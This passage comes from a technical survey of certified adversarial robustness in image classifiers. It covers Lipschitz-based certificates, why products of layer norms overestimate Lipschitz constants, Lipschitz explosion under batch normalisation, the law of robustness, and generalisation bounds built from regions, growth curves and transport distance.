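On ImageNet, LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255 and, in a separately trained version, 22.4% at a radius of 1. Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, does better at the larger radius. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists 45.0% for a 2020 version that combines smoothing with adversarial training. However, smoothing requires many evaluations, and its guarantee holds only with high probability. For ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*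 (2026) instead calls Lipschitz-based methods the "unquestioned state-of-the-art".

A known constant does not prevent overfitting. When Hu and colleagues enlarged their CIFAR-10 network from 64 to 256 million weights without adding data, clean accuracy rose from 81.5% to 85.0%, but certified accuracy at radius 108/255 fell from 45.9% to 43.3%. They attribute this to robust overfitting on a small dataset, and adding generated images raised the larger network's certified accuracy at that radius to 54.9%. At radius 36/255 the larger network was better even without the generated images, so the decline affects only the larger radii. Such overfitting is possible in theory because a function with Λ = 1 can fit any labels on the training images, with margins limited only by the distances between those images.

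More training data also improves certified accuracy, but slowly. Brau and colleagues cite measurements on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five points.

### Why layer norms overestimate the constant

One can also bound Λ for an ordinary network by multiplying the norms of its layers. The product is a valid upper bound but usually far too large, because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the one the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse. Each has a norm of 10, so the product is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product also ignores which ReLU units are active, as *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) notes, so it allows for combinations that no real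 image produces.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured how much the product of spectral norms can overestimate a network's Lipschitz constant. They compared the product with a lower bound on the constant, the steepest slope of the network at any training image. For a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, the two differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the product was already around 10²⁷ before training. A PAC-Bayes bound that contains this product also contains the overestimate.

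The lower bound seems to be much closer than the upper bound to the true Lipschitz constant. In a two-dimensional problem, Khromov and Singh sampled a million points across the whole input space. The steepest slope they found was 135.8 at the training points and 144.2 over the whole space, while the product gave an upper bound of 389.1. On ImageNet, they looked for steeper slopes by blending the images where an 18-layer ResNet was steepest, but the slopes at the blends were less than twice as large as at the original images. Sampled slopes still can't provide a certificate, because they only give a lower bound on the constant and a certificate needs an upper bound.

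Even the exact global constant would describe only the steepest place in the input space. In *SPLITZ* (2024), bounds on the slope of the same network near CIFAR-10 test images vary considerably from image to image. A network can therefore have a very large Λ because of one small steep region and still resist attacks on nearly every real image. *Beyond Lipschitz* (2026) instead measures how much a network's output changes between pairs of data points, and gets a constant of about 0.01 for AlexNet on ImageNet. But such pairs can miss the steep places that an attacker would find, because an attacked image lies much closer to its original than two photographs usually lie to each other.

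### The constants in the stability bounds

The stability bounds depend on different constants, L and L_z. L limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and L_z limits how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. The examples in earlier sections set both to 1 because no measured values were available.

A linear classifier shows how optimistic that is. The gradient of its logistic loss with respect to the weights can have almost the same ℓ2 norm as the image, so L is about 28 for a uniformly grey CIFAR-10 image. If each of the 3,072 weights has magnitude 0.01 and the image lies on the decision boundary, L_z in the ℓ∞ norm is at least 185. The largest step size that Xiao and colleagues' convex theorem allows is then about 0.005. With ε = 8/255, a single step of that size makes the attack term in their bound about 1.7.

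For deep networks, the closest evidence concerns curvature. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) examined the second derivatives of the adversarial loss for networks trained with different budgets, and found that the effective smoothness constant near the trained weights rose consistently with ε. It also found that the recomputed attack perturbations stayed almost the same after a small move of the trained weights in a random direction, but changed dramatically after one in a direction of sharp curvature. This supports the idea that jumps in the attack make the adversarial loss rough. But the paper measures neither L nor L_z, and a uniform bound has to allow for the worst direction even if training rarely moves that way.

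Batch normalisation, which most ResNets use, may leave these networks with no useful L. It divides each internal feature by its size across the current batch. Halving a layer's weights before this division doesn't change the output, so the gradient with respect to those weights doubles. The gradient grows without limit as the weights shrink towards zero, so L is infinite unless training keeps the weights away from zero.

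In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove that excluding tiny weights is not enough. The Lipschitz constants with respect to inputs and weights can both grow exponentially with depth, even if every layer has a norm of at most 1 and no activation function. The proof for inputs compares a batch whose features are linearly dependent with an almost identical batch whose features are barely linearly independent. Each normalisation enlarges the small difference between them until the two outputs are far apart.

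These are worst-case weights, not measurements of trained networks. The theorem also applies to normalisation by batch, whereas networks normally use fixed averages at test time. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, noise that added new independent directions to an image reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise within the image's existing directions, which supports the mechanism.

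Batch normalisation causes a second problem for stability proofs. The proofs assume a separate loss for each example, but batch normalisation makes the loss on one image depend on the other images in its batch. Replacing one image can therefore change the gradients of all the others.

### The law of robustness

A small constant may also require a large network. Bubeck and Sellke proved in *A universal law of robustness via isoperimetry* (2021) that fitting noisy data smoothly takes far more weights than merely fitting them. Their theorem has three conditions:

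1. The model has p weights of reasonable size, and its output changes gradually with them.
2. The d-dimensional inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that any function with constant Λ stays within about Λ/√d of its average on most inputs. Points drawn evenly from a sphere of radius 1 have this property.
3. The labels, which lie between −1 and 1, contain noise with average variance σ² > 0 that no function of the input can predict.

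If a model's mean squared training error is below the noise level by τ, so that it has fitted some of the noise, then with high probability

Λ ≥ c·τ·√(nd/p),

apart from logarithms, where c is a constant. Fitting n labels takes roughly n weights, but keeping Λ bounded takes on the order of nd.

The proof is a counting argument. By isoperimetry, a fixed function with constant Λ is nearly constant on most inputs, so it matches the noise in n random examples to the extent τ with probability about exp(−ndτ²/Λ²). A model with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithms. One of them is likely to match the noise only if p is at least about ndτ²/Λ², which rearranges to the formula.

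For CIFAR-10, nd is 154 million. Suppose there are two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and 10% of the labels are flipped. The noise variance is then 0.36, so τ = 0.36 for a perfect fit. The networks in Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments had between 6 million and 316 million weights. With c = 1 and images scaled to length 1, the formula requires Λ to be at least 1.8 for the smallest network and 0.25 for the largest.

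Neither value rules out robustness. A score of ±1 cannot change sign within a distance of 1/Λ. For Λ = 1.8, this distance is 0.55 of the image's length, or about 15 for an unscaled image of length 27.7, compared with 1.74 for the usual attack. With these numbers, the law rules out a certificate of 1.74 only for networks with fewer than about 80,000 weights. Real images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent directions, which would weaken the bound further. Even where the law forces a large Λ, the network may still be robust near typical images, because Λ is a global constant.

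### From the law to the robust generalisation gap

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robust generalisation. More and colleagues approach the question with a lower bound on the gap. Take a model with constant Λ, outputs between −1 and 1, and squared loss, and write R̂ for its clean training error. An ℓ2 attack of size ε moves an output by at most Λε, so the adversarial training loss is at most (√R̂ + Λε)². The loss on new data is at least the noise level σ². Therefore

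robust generalisation gap ≥ σ² − (√R̂ + Λε)².

In the example with 10% flipped labels, a model that fits them perfectly has a gap of at least 0.36 without an attack. With Λ = 1 and ε = 0.5, this lower bound falls to 0.11, and it is vacuous once Λε reaches 0.6. The bound shows that fitting noise creates a gap, but it cannot explain why robust generalisation is worse than standard generalisation, because it shrinks as the attack grows while the measured gap increases.

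To find how large Λ must be, More and colleagues combine the inequality with upper bounds on Rademacher complexity. When they consider all functions with Lipschitz constant Λ, they find that fitting noise requires Λ to grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d), which matches earlier work for arbitrary bounded distributions. For 50,000 images with 3,072 input values each, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, and doubling it would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images.

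When they restrict the analysis to functions with a small expected loss, the lower bound on Λ also depends on ε, and they conclude that the order of growth changes at this local scale. However, the theorem assumes only that the clean training error is below the noise level, so it also applies to the same functions with ε = 0, which gives a larger lower bound on Λ that again grows as n^(1/d). The dependence on ε therefore comes from the method of proof and does not show that robust networks behave differently.

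### Bounds from regions, growth curves and transport

Some bounds use sensitivity near the data instead of a global constant. The idea behind one family, as the survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) describes it, is that a test example similar to a training example should have a similar loss. Divide the input space into K regions, and let v be the largest difference in loss between a training example and any other example with the same label in its region. For a loss between 0 and 1, the classical bound on the generalisation gap is

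v + √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/p)) / n).

With n = 50,000, p = 0.05 and 1,000 regions, the second term is 0.17. But for error rates, v is 1 if any region contains both a correctly classified training example and a possible input that the network gets wrong, which makes the bound vacuous. Regions small enough to prevent this are far too numerous, because even halving the range of each CIFAR-10 input value creates 2³⁰⁷² regions.

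*Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization* (2024) shows that when classes overlap, the older bounds cannot converge to the true error of even the best possible classifier. It proposes new bounds that depend on the trained model, two of which are often non-vacuous for networks trained on ImageNet. In *Upper Bounds on the Generalization Error of Deep Learning Models*, Nuhu, Kebria and colleagues (2026) scale the sensitivity term by the number of stable and unstable samples in each region, so the worst region alone no longer determines the bound. On ImageNet, their bounds were consistently non-vacuous, tighter than earlier ones and close to the measured error for a range of robust networks. Although these theorems use the word "robustness", they bound the error on unaltered new images, not the error under attack.

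*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) replaces the Lipschitz constant with a curve that shows how much the loss can grow when a training example moves a given distance. Suppose the loss can rise from 0 to 1 within a distance of 0.01 but can never exceed 1. The Lipschitz constant is 100, so at a distance of 0.05 the Lipschitz bound allows an increase of 5, while the curve allows only 1. Chu takes the highest such curve among the training examples, then the smallest concave function above it. This function limits the average loss on every distribution within a given transport distance of the training set. Transport distance is the average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other.

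If the true data distribution lies within that distance, the result bounds the clean loss on new data. The distance needed is of order n^(−1/d), which is 0.996 for CIFAR-10 and hardly shrinks with more images. If every example may move by up to ε, rather than ε on average, the same framework describes the adversarial loss on the training set. Chu also bounds the difference between adversarial and ordinary Rademacher complexity, with no factor for the network's depth or width. This result concerns generalisation under attack, but only through a bound for a whole class of networks.

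Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, bound adversarial risk on new data directly. They consider the classifier that is most robust on the training set among all possible classifiers, not just neural networks, and show that its expected adversarial risk exceeds the lowest achievable by at most order n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3.

Their attacker may move an example any distance, but the penalty rises steeply beyond ε. With a strict budget, the best achievable risk can jump when the data change slightly. Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally common classes, each a single point in the plane, at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 1 can move all three to the origin, so the best classifier is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third point moves outwards even slightly, the attacker can no longer make it coincide with either of the others,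 and the best error drops to one third. No bound that changes gradually with the data can account for such a jump.

When the data's effective dimension is lower than the number of pixels, Kim and Kwon replace d with any k above that effective dimension. With k = 30 and n = 50,000 images, n^(−1/k) is 0.70, and halving it requires about a billion times as many images. The theorem's constants raise the bound to more than 850, although the classification loss cannot exceed 1.
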